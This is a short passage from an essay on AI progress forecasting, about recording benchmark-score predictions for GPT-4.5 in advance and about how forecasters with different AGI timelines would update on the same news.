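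Experts could record their expected reactions in advance, and Lifland has built part of what they would need. In a post on his forum profile, he shared a spreadsheet for entering 10th, 50th and 90th percentile predictions of GPT-4.5's scores on various benchmarks six months after its release. He spent about two hours on his own forecasts and kept them in a separate file to avoid influencing other people. But the spreadsheet didn't cover how each score would change a person's timeline.

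That is a serious gap, because people can agree about a benchmark score and still disagree about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But it notes that someone can have a long timeline because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI, and describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company with longer timelines.

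How someone should respond to news also depends on their starting forecast. One forecaster, discussing news about AI progress, wrote that Kokotajlo had given 50% to AGI by 2027 and should lower it a bit. The forecaster was at 20–25% and expected to stay there, and he thought someone at 10% or less should probably go up. Forecasters could have recorded these differences before the news arrived by adding a column to Lifland's spreadsheet for the probability of AGI by a fixed date after each possible score.
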